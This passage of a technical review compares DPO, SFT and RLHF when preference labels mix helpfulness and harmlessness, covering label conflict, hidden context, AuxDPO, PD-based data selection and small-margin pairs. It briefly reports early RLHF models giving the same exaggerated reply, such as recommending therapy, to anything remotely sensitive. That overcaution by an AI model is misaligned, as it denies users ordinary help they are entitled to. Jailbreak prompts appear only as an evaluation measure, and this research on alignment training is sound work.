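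Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce user satisfaction in the worst case. Suppose that users would pick a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time and that each user labels one pair. Then, for any training method, there are populations whose average satisfaction would be about 2.5 times as high with the best possible model as with the trained one. RLHF and DPO have worse guarantees. Their shortfall has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, which is common in practice, for instance when every pair must contain one safe and one unsafe response. These results describe worst cases, so they are weak evidence about a typical dataset.

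### What information about annotators buys

Knowing which labels came from the same user is enough to tell the two populations apart. If each user compares A and B twice, independently, 36% choose A both times in the population where everybody slightly prefers A, compared with 51% in the divided population. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of labels to estimate how much users' reward gaps vary, and add a correction for this variation to the DPO loss. They tested it on an artificial problem with three types of user, where ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response even though responses further out on either side had higher average reward. The corrected version moved to those better responses.

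If every type labels every pair, DPO can learn exactly the model that maximises average reward by training only on the pairs where all types agree. This works because, under Bradley-Terry, the odds of all types choosing A rather than all choosing B depend on the sum of their reward gaps, which is the average gap times the number of types. Shirali and colleagues also prove that with more than three types, any loss of this general form must ignore pairs on which types disagree if it is to find the right model reliably.

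This is the closest the theory comes to requiring uniform data for DPO. Uniform here means that all types agree on a particular pair, which can't be determined from a dataset with one anonymous label per pair. Using only helpful data, or only harmless data, does not ensure that agreement.

Shirali and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts and responses, with new labels from three artificial types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The DPO model's implicit rewards agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs when trained with one anonymous label per pair, and on 71.7% when trained with unanimous labels. Real annotators would probably provide a smaller gain, because the researchers redrew each pair's labels until all three types agreed.

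A separate reward model trained on the same anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of pairs, 22 points more than DPO. Using unanimous labels improved DPO by only about four points. Most of DPO's errors in this experiment therefore came from something other than the mixture of tastes. The limits that Gopalan and colleagues describe are one possible explanation, since these runs used LoRA adapters, but ordinary training difficulties could also explain the errors.

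### A hidden aim in HH-RLHF

Labelling with different aims has the same effect as labelling by different people if the data does not record which aim was behind each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues call any such unrecorded influence hidden context. They trained separate reward models on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, the harmless part, and both together. They then checked whether each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

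| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer | Variation explained ($r^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The last column shows how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. It comes from modified reward models that give each response a range of scores. The value for the combined data is well below both of the others, so the method detected the hidden context without any record of the two aims. The range can also be used to choose between responses. A variant that scored each response by the bottom of its range preferred the harmful answer in only 13.4% of cases, and still picked the more helpful answer 66.2% of the time.

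On both tests, the ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored between the two trained for a single aim. It lost only 4.4 points of helpfulness, probably because the prompt usually shows which aim applies. Hidden context therefore explains a reward model that is too tolerant of jailbreaks, but it doesn't explain why the mixed DPO model of Thakkar and colleagues did worse than the models trained on each part of its data. The comparison is loose because the datasets and tests differed and these reward models did not generate responses.

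### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a variant of DPO for models that cannot express the true reward. It adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. The offsets absorb the part of the reward that the model cannot express, so that it no longer distorts the rest. To stop them from absorbing everything, AuxDPO allows only offsets that would not change the result of RLHF if added to the true reward.

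In the example with three responses, a permitted set of offsets must have the same value for responses 1 and 2. The true rewards can then be split exactly:

$$(1,\,2,\,0) = -0.5\times(1,\,-1,\,0) + (1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

The model can express the part with the factor −0.5, which becomes $\theta$, and the offsets supply the rest. The counts no longer matter because the sum of the two matches every pair. AuxDPO reaches $\theta = -0.5$ with both sets of counts, for an average reward of 1.20. With the uneven counts, IPO scored 0.969, as did DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability.

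The researchers also tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In all twelve comparisons, models trained with AuxDPO ranked a correct or preferred answer above a worse one more often than models trained with DPO. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on either UltraFeedback or questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and tested it on other MMLU-Pro questions. The scores are the percentages of questions it answered correctly.

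| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

These are large gains, but it isn't clear that they come from fixing misspecification. The models in these runs have far more parameters than the data has responses, and in that case usually only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly. Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint loosely, one small batch at a time, and add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. The offsets may therefore help in some other way, for example by reducing the influence of pairs that are hard to fit. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when they trained only the last layer or a very small adapter, which is more consistent with the misspecification explanation.

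None of the language-model experiments varied the number of comparisons, so only the three-response example shows that AuxDPO makes training less sensitive to which comparisons are used. AuxDPO's guarantee also assumes that all labels come from a single true reward, so it does not cover data that mixes helpfulness with harmlessness or combines labels from people with different tastes. On such data, even a perfectly flexible model would rank responses by Borda count.

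## How much damage does mixing do, and does it grow with the amount of conflict?

The first measurements come from reward models. After collecting HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The training mixtures ranged from entirely helpful to entirely harmless comparisons in steps of 10%, and each contained about 42,000 comparisons, so only their proportions differed.

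A model trained on one aim alone did much worse than chance on the other. For example, a model trained only on helpful comparisons usually scored the more harmful of two answers higher. Adding data for the missing aim corrected this, but small models were more sensitive to the exact proportions. The accuracy of the largest models rose steeply once the mixture contained some of each aim and then stayed nearly flat over a wide range, while small models had a more distinct peak in the middle. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the loss on harmless comparisons by ten, accuracy on helpful comparisons fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

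The paper's explanation is that a reward model may learn to classify a request first and then score the answers by the standard for that class, and that larger models do this better. A larger model would then represent the two wifi prompts less alike, so $k$ would be smaller and the two groups of labels would interfere less.

Bai and colleagues combined HH-RLHF with comparisons of text summaries, an unrelated task. Large reward models trained on the combination did as well on each part as models trained on that part alone. Variety in the data therefore seems to do little harm unless the standards for judging responses conflict.

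Combining helpful and harmless data did have side effects. Reward models trained on both were slightly underconfident, meaning that raters preferred the higher-scoring response more often than the scores implied. Some early language models trained with RLHF also gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think these models had learned too much harmlessness, which is easy to achieve, and too little helpfulness. Using a larger share of helpful prompts partly solved the problem. This work appeared a year before DPO, so it doesn't compare DPO with SFT.

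### Raising the share of conflicting labels

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, varied the amount of conflict and trained a model with DPO at each level. They used UltraFeedback, which rates every response separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. For each prompt, they took the response that had the highest average rating and paired it with another chosen at random. They then picked one of the four criteria for each pair and labelled the pair by that criterion alone. The result resembles a dataset pooled from four groups of annotators, each with its own instructions.

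They define conflict by comparing each label with an overall preference. If $r_k$ is the reward under criterion $k$ and $r^*$ the true overall reward, a label conflicts when

$$r_k(x,y_w) > r_k(x,y_l) \quad\text{but}\quad r^*(x,y_w) < r^*(x,y_l).$$

By this definition, nearly 30% of the samples in UltraFeedback contain an explicit conflict. This differs from label conflict between two similar prompts because a single label can conflict on its own. Zhang and colleagues attribute these conflicts mainly to poor data rather than to real trade-offs between the criteria. If they are right, a conflicting label is close to a wrong label, although the errors follow a pattern because they come from particular criteria.

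They made three versions of the dataset, with 10%, 20% and 30% conflicting labels, by changing how often they used each criterion to label a pair. The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on general instructions. For comparison, they also relabelled all the pairs by a single standard, either the average of the four ratings or UltraFeedback's separate overall rating.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Win score |
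|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 14.00% | 7.08% | 0.64 |
| DPO, 10% conflict | 21.14% | 15.18% | 1.08 |
| DPO, 30% conflict | 16.44% | 13.40% | 0.96 |
| DPO, labels from average rating | 22.21% | 16.63% | 1.15 |
| DPO, labels from overall rating | 19.96% | 14.35% | 1.00 |

The win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge model's tendency to favour long answers. For the win score, a different judge compared each model with the one trained on overall ratings, using five other sets of prompts. A score of 1 means as many wins as losses.

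More conflict did more damage, and the win score at 20% conflict (1.01) was between the scores at 10% and 30%. The size of the effect depends on the measure. Going from 10% to 30% conflict removed two thirds of DPO's gain in the length-controlled win rate, but only 22% of its gain in the raw win rate and 27% of its gain in the win score. The 27% may be too low, because the detailed results for the five sets average 0.91 at 30% conflict instead of 0.96, which would make the loss 39%. The larger loss in the length-controlled win rate than in the raw win rate suggests that the model trained on more conflict also wrote longer answers.

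A small amount of conflict may do no measurable harm. The model trained with 10% conflict did slightly better than the one trained on labels from the overall rating, and slightly worse than the one trained on labels from the average rating. The overall-rating labels should contain little or no conflict by definition. At this level of conflict, the choice of standard mattered at least as much as whether the data followed a single standard.

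These results show that conflict harms DPO, but not whether it harms DPO more than SFT, because Zhang and colleagues trained no model with SFT on the chosen responses. The row they label "SFT" is the starting model. They also varied the amount of conflict for only one model, and their judges rewarded overall quality. A judge scoring only honesty might have rated some of the conflicting labels more favourably.

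### Keeping the pairs on which the criteria agree

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a way to choose better pairs. They began with an RLHF objective that maximises the average reward over all $\kappa$ criteria, and derived a loss for a pair labelled by criterion $k$:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\kappa M + \text{PD}\big), \qquad \text{PD} = -\sum_{k'\neq k}\big[r_{k'}(x,y_w) - r_{k'}(x,y_l)\big].$$

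$M$ is the usual DPO margin, $\beta\Delta_w - \beta\Delta_l$. The new term, preference divergence (PD), is the negative of the chosen response's total lead on the other criteria. Suppose the label is based on honesty, and the chosen response leads by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on the other three criteria. PD is then −1.8, and the pair starts training with a weight of 86% instead of DPO's usual 50%. If the chosen response instead trails by 0.5 and 0.7 on two of those criteria and leads by 0.2 on the third, PD is +1.0 and the starting weight is 27%.

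Training with this loss improved on ordinary DPO, but selecting data by PD generally worked better. The selection method keeps only the pairs with the most negative PD, usually 30% of the dataset, and trains on them with ordinary DPO. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, selecting these pairs minimises both an upper and a lower bound on the new loss. The proof supports the method but doesn't guarantee that it finds the best subset, because the loss can lie anywhere between the bounds.

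Computing PD requires rewards for criteria that nobody used to label the pair. Zhang and colleagues avoid labelling pairs again by estimating these rewards with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 30% of the pairs with different instructions for each criterion. They correct the scores for response length and limit each criterion's lead to between −1 and 1. For Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, selection and training together took 18.6 hours of processor time, compared with 33.6 hours for DPO on the full dataset.

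The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows.

| Pairs used for DPO | 10% conflict | 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21.14% | 16.44% |
| Random 30% | 19.56% | 18.82% |
| 30% with the most negative PD | 26.11% | 24.71% |

Raising conflict from 10% to 30% lowered performance by 1.4 points with selection, compared with 4.7 using all the data. But removing conflict accounts for only part of selection's benefit. With 10% conflict, selection gained 5.0 points over using all the data, while relabelling every pair by its average rating gained only 1.1. Selection also picks out pairs with a large difference in quality, because a very negative PD means that all the criteria clearly favour the same response. With 30% conflict, relabelling would gain 5.8 points, compared with 8.3 for selection, so conflict explains much more of the damage at that level.

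With 30% conflict, training on a random subset of fewer than a third of the pairs gave a better result than training on all of them, although the proportion of conflicting labels was the same. With 10% conflict, more data helped. This may be because DPO first learns what most pairs have in common and later fits the conflicting ones individually. The 2.4-point difference could also be chance, since Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the win rates vary between runs.

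They also trained on the opposite subset, the 30% of pairs with the highest PD. The win score was 0.64 before DPO. Training on this subset left it almost unchanged at 0.63 for the dataset with 10% conflict, but lowered it to 0.59 with 20% conflict and 0.47 with 30%. This makes sense because conflicting labels can fill at most a third of the subset when they are 10% of the whole dataset, but can fill all of it when they are 30%.

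The same thing happened with 30,000 pairs from Taobao Live, Alibaba's live-shopping service, where the task was to write sales scripts. The model scored 1 before DPO, 0.48 after training on the 30% of pairs with the highest PD, 1.33 after training on the full dataset and 1.43 after training on the 30% with the lowest PD. These results confirm that DPO teaches a model the wrong preference when the labels mostly oppose the overall preference. They provide little evidence on whether such labels interfere with what the model learns from the other pairs.

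### What a mixed reward model loses

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) examine interference between helpfulness and harmlessness more closely in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, starting from six small language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each of the six on helpful data, harmless data or both, using three random seeds for each combination.

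Their main measure is retention. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the sets of test items that the helpful, harmless and mixed models judge correctly. Then

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS}\cap(C_H\cup C_S)|}{|C_H\cup C_S|}.$$

Retention is the share of the items solved by at least one single-aim model that the mixed model also solves. It averaged 0.57 on tests of helpfulness and 0.62 on tests of harmlessness. The mixed model retained simple skills well, such as choosing the better of two ordinary answers or preferring an answer that refuses an offensive request. Retention was lowest, at about 0.24, on several tests in which the worse answer looks attractive but doesn't follow the instructions.

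Retention compares the mixed model with the best of two others, which often disagree completely, so we can't conclude that mixing destroyed about 40% of what the models had learned. If the two disagreed on every item with two possible answers, one of them would always be right, and retention on those items would equal the mixed model's accuracy. A model that guessed at random would have a retention of about 0.5 on such items, whatever the other two did.

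The accuracies themselves are easier to interpret. These are averages over all the base models and seeds.

| Test | Helpful model | Harmless model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers refusing a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Prefers refusing an offensive request | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Prefers answering a harmless request that sounds alarming | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Picks the better of two ordinary answers (easy) | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
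| Rejects an attractive answer to a slightly different instruction | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

The mixed model scored between the two single-aim models on 15 of the 25 tests. It beat both on four and fell below both on six, by at most 2.1 points. Neither this model nor the mixed reward model of Siththaranjan and colleagues had anything like the large drop in Thakkar and colleagues' mixed DPO model.

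The harmless model may do well in the last row of the table simply because it favours answers that look less helpful, which is correct when the more attractive answer is deceptive. This would also explain why it chose the worse of two ordinary answers more than 80% of the time. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest instead that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers.

Even when the mixed model ranked two answers correctly, its scores were closer to zero than those of the single-aim models. Some of this drop in confidence is appropriate, because the mixed model can't always identify which aim applies. But Bai and colleagues had found that mixed reward models are less confident than their accuracy justifies, so part of the drop is probably an error. In RLHF, smaller differences between scores would also give the language model a weaker training signal.

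Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause inside the models. They ranked neurons, the individual units in a network's layers, by their average activation on helpful or harmless data and took the top 10% for each aim. About half of these neurons were the same in the helpful and the harmless model, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to one aim lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

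To see what the shared neurons do, they copied activations from each single-aim model into the mixed one. They scored each test +1 if both copies moved the result in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On tests of harmlessness, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. The two aims therefore seem to depend on some of the same neurons in opposite ways, which is consistent with competition for the same parameters. The evidence for competition comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tests, since the average on tests of helpfulness was only −0.04.

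The overlap itself is weaker evidence. All three versions of a model start from the same weights, and some neurons may be highly active on almost any text. These neurons would appear in both groups, and switching them off would have a large effect, even if they had nothing to do with either aim. The 30% chance level allows for differences between layers but not for such neurons.

The small size of the models also limits the result. We can measure the damage from mixing as how far the mixed model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF data falls below the average accuracy of the two single-aim models on their own data. In the SmolLM2 family, this difference shrinks from about 6 points at 135 million parameters to 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. In the older GPT-2 family, it is about 5 points for the small model, 3.5 for the medium one and 6 for the large one, whose results varied widely between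 seeds. The SmolLM2 trend agrees with what Bai and colleagues found up to 52 billion parameters. If it continues, the models developers use today would lose much less accuracy than these averages suggest.

Tanwar and Atanasova did not train SFT or DPO models, and they list DPO as future work. A reward model also doesn't generate responses, so it can't show likelihood displacement.

### Are random errors worse than conflict?

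Random errors weaken a majority but do not reverse it. Suppose a share $p$ of labels favours complying, and somebody flips a random share $\varepsilon$ of all the labels. The new share $p'$ satisfies

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big).$$

Flipping 10% of labels leaves 80% of the majority's lead over an even split. Flipping 40% leaves only 20% of it, so a 90% majority shrinks to 58%. An SFT model would then comply 58% of the time. A fully trained DPO model acts much like a majority vote, and would still comply 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that complies half the time.

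But DPO gets less of this protection in a short training run. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the average initial update to the log-odds is proportional to $p' - \frac12$, so flipping 40% of the labels shrinks it by 80%. With only one label per prompt, a large model may also memorise the wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

Random label flips do considerable harm to DPO. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) flipped up to 40% of the labels in about 30,000 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, trained models on them and tested the models on clean data. With the original labels, DPO raised the safety win rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 44.9% to 73.7%, and that of the older Pythia-2.8B from 40.2% to 44.2%. DPO's win rate dropped markedly as the share of flipped labels grew. Variants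 of DPO designed for noisy labels lost less, but their win rates also fell considerably when the noise was severe.

The original labels may not have been clean either. One of those variants, Dr. DPO, reached 83.8% with Llama-3.2-3B on the unflipped labels. Yang and colleagues also report SFT results for the original labels, but when they discuss the flips, they compare DPO only with other preference-based methods. The prediction that SFT copes worse with random errors therefore remains open.

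Earlier experiments suggest that the damage can be very large. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which ten percentage points more noise lowered win rates by tens of points, and an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets may be wrong or inconsistent. Adding 20 points more conflict lowered the win rate of Zhang and colleagues' model by only 4.7 points. This doesn't show that conflict is milder than noise, because the model's win rate against GPT-4 started at 14% and could fall by at most 14 points.

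If the conflicting labels of Zhang and colleagues acted like random errors, raising their share from 10% to 30% would halve the initial push, from 80% of its full strength to 40%, by the formula for random flips. DPO's measured gain fell by between 22% and 66%, depending on the measure. So the damage is roughly what random errors at the same rate might do, although a weaker push need not reduce a win rate in proportion. Flipping random labels in the same pairs, at the same rates, would show whether conflict has any effect beyond that of ordinary errors.

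Unlike random errors, conflicting labels can be concentrated in certain kinds of prompt. If one criterion supplies most of the labels for one kind of prompt, it can reverse the majority there even when it conflicts with only a tenth of the labels in the whole dataset. Random flips would have to affect more than half of the labels to do the same. The overall share of conflicting labels is therefore a poor guide to the worst damage, which could be confined to a few topics and barely affect the average win rate.

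Real disagreement between people leaves much of DPO's benefit intact. Cao and colleagues trained two models on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 annotators who often disagree. DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 21.1% to 28.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 29.7% to 36.7%. Giving less weight to annotators who seemed unreliable added another 3.0 and 4.4 points. The same technique added 7.0 and 3.3 points on UltraFeedback-based data that did not identify annotators, so the extra points on MultiPref are not a reliable measure of how much damage disagreement does.

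## On the same preference pairs, when does SFT do better than DPO, and when worse?

To test directly whether conflict harms DPO more than SFT, researchers would need to train models with both methods on the same pairs at several levels of conflict. No published comparison seems to do this. Thakkar and colleagues compared one data mixture with its two parts, and later studies that use both methods on the same data vary other things, such as the quality of the responses. Those later studies still show that the ranking of SFT and DPO can change easily even when the labels stay equally consistent.

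### Chosen responses that are worse than the model's own

DPO has its clearest advantage when the chosen responses are poor. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs. These are averages over eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills:

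| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The formulas for fully trained models predict this result. Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly 80% of the time. The chosen responses come from a weaker model that is right 70% of the time, and the rejected ones from a still weaker model that is right 60% of the time. SFT copies the chosen responses, so accuracy falls to 70%. With $\beta = 1$, DPO multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

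$$\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.6/0.4} \approx 1.56,$$

which raises accuracy to 86%. In this example, 39% of the pairs with one right and one wrong answer have the wrong answer marked as chosen. DPO can therefore improve the model with many bad labels, as long as the majority points the right way.

Geng and colleagues also tested the idea on an easily counted feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 before this training. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs where both responses had three headings barely changed the original average. The pairs that preferred three headings to two had trained the model to add headings, without limiting it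 to three.

At a larger scale, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on pairs of responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1.5-billion one, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. Its average score over eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, built with much stronger models and GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0.

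These experiments vary the quality of the responses, and all the labels in a dataset follow one rule. In a further check relevant to label conflict, GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs and disagreed with the size rule on 19.5% of them. DPO gave nearly the same average on the new labels (62.9) as on the original ones, so the original labels GPT-4o disagreed with did no visible harm to the average.

To explain why weak pairs can help, Geng and colleagues analyse a simple classifier whose parameters form a vector $\theta$. Two teachers with unit vectors $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ label the same inputs, and training raises the probability of the first teacher's labels relative to the second's. The average update points along $\theta_c - \theta_r$. If $\theta^*$ is the perfect classifier, then

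$$(\theta_c - \theta_r)\cdot\theta^* = \alpha_c - \alpha_r,$$

where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how well each teacher agrees with $\theta^*$. This is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however bad both are. The teachers' mistakes also enter the update, but with many parameters they are mostly unrelated to the student's own mistakes. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the proof guarantees that at least 90% of possible teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 parameters.

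The theorem uses a simplified loss without a reference model, and it explains DPO's success better than SFT's failure. In the same setting, briefly imitating the better teacher would usually help the student too, because their mistakes are unrelated. Only longer training would lower the student to 70%.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a large open project, similarly found that more SFT on reasoning written by the model Qwen3-32B made an already fine-tuned model worse. Training with DPO on the same reasoning, paired with much worse responses, made it better.

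### Better chosen responses help both methods

When the chosen responses are much better than the model's own, SFT recovers much of DPO's advantage. Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu-3-8B-SFT model and gave each UltraFeedback prompt five responses, which a reward model ranked. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, TruthfulQA whether it avoids common falsehoods, and GSM8K whether it can solve school maths problems. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

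| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the best response | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| DPO, best over second best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, second worst over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

With the best responses as chosen and the worst as rejected, DPO beat SFT on all five tests, but by less than a point on AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K. With the second-best responses as rejected, DPO did worse than SFT on those two tests. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, DPO on best-over-worst pairs beat SFT on four of the five tests.

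The table also shows that the chosen response affected DPO's results more than the rejected one. Using the second-best response as the rejected one, instead of the worst, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.9 points, while using the second-worst response as the chosen one, instead of the best, lowered it by 10.7. Both changes narrow the gap in quality within each pair. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses fixed and changed only the gap. Reducing it from 3.54 to 1.92 on the reward model's scale lowered the score by 1.4 points, and reducing it from 4.51 to 1.34 in a different set lowered the score by 0.8.

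They also identify a case in which DPO almost becomes SFT. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones during training. Averaged over a model's own responses, the gradient of the log-probability is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. The push against the rejected responses therefore cancels on average at the start, when all pairs have the same weight. For a small $\beta$, this leaves

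$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(L_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

This kind of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, while SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8. On the other four tests, their scores differed by less than a point.

Pan and colleagues conclude that one can't reasonably expect DPO to produce responses much better than the chosen ones. Geng and colleagues found at least modest exceptions. For example, when they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer responses from a Llama model that scores 75.7% on GSM8K over those from an even weaker model, Tülu's score rose from 76.0% to 81.5%. They also report that improving the chosen responses beyond the level of the model being trained brings little extra benefit.

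The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The first study found a large effect of chosen quality mainly on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the style and helpfulness of whole answers. At a similar gap, better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 to 2.8 on GSM8K. The second study averages over eleven tests, most of which measure knowledge and reasoning. It also found a smaller gain when the chosen responses were much worse than the model's own, so chosen quality does matter at the lower end.

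SFT needs good chosen responses more than DPO does. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, SFT helped only when a stronger model had written the chosen responses, and DPO with responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model produced a larger gain than SFT with responses from the 72-billion-parameter one. That comparison slightly favours DPO, because they took the best of several DPO runs for each source of chosen responses. The starting model had also already had SFT on data from strong models, so further SFT may have had little to add.

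### Pairs with a small rating gap

SFT may be better than DPO for pairs whose responses are almost equally good. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses. They trained Llama-3-8B with SFT on ordinary conversations, then with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The smaller the gap, the lower the model's win rate and the more slowly it learned to rank the training pairs correctly.

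They then developed MixDPO, which trains with DPO on the pairs from the largest rating gap to the smallest, but switches to SFT for the last 7,387 pairs, whose ratings differ by less than 0.5. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4.1.

| Training | Llama, length-controlled | Llama, raw | Mistral, length-controlled | Mistral, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73% | 10.19% | 2.39% | 1.24% |
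| SFT on all chosen responses | 0.27% | 1.74% | 2.86% | 2.61% |
| SFT on chosen and rejected responses | 0.19% | 1.24% | 2.18% | 1.86% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% | 5.14% | 4.72% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% | 7.67% | 6.71% |

SFT on all the chosen responses made the Llama model much worse and the Mistral model slightly better. Pan and colleagues found a large gain from SFT on responses to UltraFeedback prompts, but they picked the best of five responses, some of them from newer models. The original chosen responses are often no better than what a recent model already writes, and SFT on such responses did harm in the weak-response experiments.

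MixDPO's advantage over DPO is less consistent on other tests. On MT-Bench, it scored higher with both models (6.17 against 5.94 with Llama). On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the Llama model trained with MixDPO won 16.6% of comparisons, while the one trained with ordinary DPO won 20.4%. The DPO models also came from an earlier project with its own training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SFT stage.

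An ablation by Pang and colleagues gives better evidence. After the same DPO stage on the sorted large-gap pairs, they either continued with DPO on the small-gap pairs, used those pairs for SFT, or discarded them. SFT gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate than discarding the pairs, but had little effect on the raw win rate. The chosen responses in these pairs were therefore useful, but perhaps only for making the model's answers shorter. SFT on a random set of chosen responses after the same DPO stage would have tested this.

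The benefit was also easily lost. With the cut-off at a gap of 1, SFT covered 18,653 pairs and the Llama model's length-controlled win rate dropped to 6.48%. With a cut-off of 1.5, SFT covered 30,653 pairs and the rate was 3.80%, the same as the starting model's, while the raw win rate was far below the starting model's. Measuring the gap with a reward model gave 7.05%, lower than ordinary DPO. Another run used DPO on the tenth of the pairs with the smallest gaps and SFT on the next tenth, which gave 8.72%. A short SFT stage helped, but a long one apparently undid the gains from DPO.

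Pang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, a tenth of a common setting, which may have made small gaps particularly harmful. At that value, the formula for many labels on one prompt implies that if 51% of labels favour one of two responses, a model that initially gave each equally often would end up giving the favoured one 98% of the time. Small gaps might do less damage at a larger $\beta$, but the study did not vary it.

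### A small gap is not a conflict

A small rating gap can have at least two causes. Two replies may be equally good by every standard, as two recipes for the same soup might be, so the label is close to a coin toss and adds noise. Or the two standards may disagree strongly, as when one reply scores 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness and the other scores 1 and 5, which makes their averages equal. The size of the gap doesn't distinguish label noise from a real conflict between aims.

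Large gaps don't rule out conflict either. The pairs for the two wifi requests could both have large gaps and still pull a model in opposite directions if it confuses the prompts. MixDPO would train on both pairs with DPO.

UltraFeedback rates each response on four criteria, so Pang and colleagues could have distinguished near-ties from pairs in which differences on the criteria cancel out, but they used only the overall rating gap. Their results therefore concern how clear each preference is, and are little evidence of whether the preferences are consistent with one another.

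Their explanation for the harm is also uncertain. They suspect likelihood displacement, because responses of similar quality may be nearly identical. But when they measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, pairs with smaller rating gaps tended to contain *less* similar responses. They call this counterintuitive and suggest that the embedding model is at fault.

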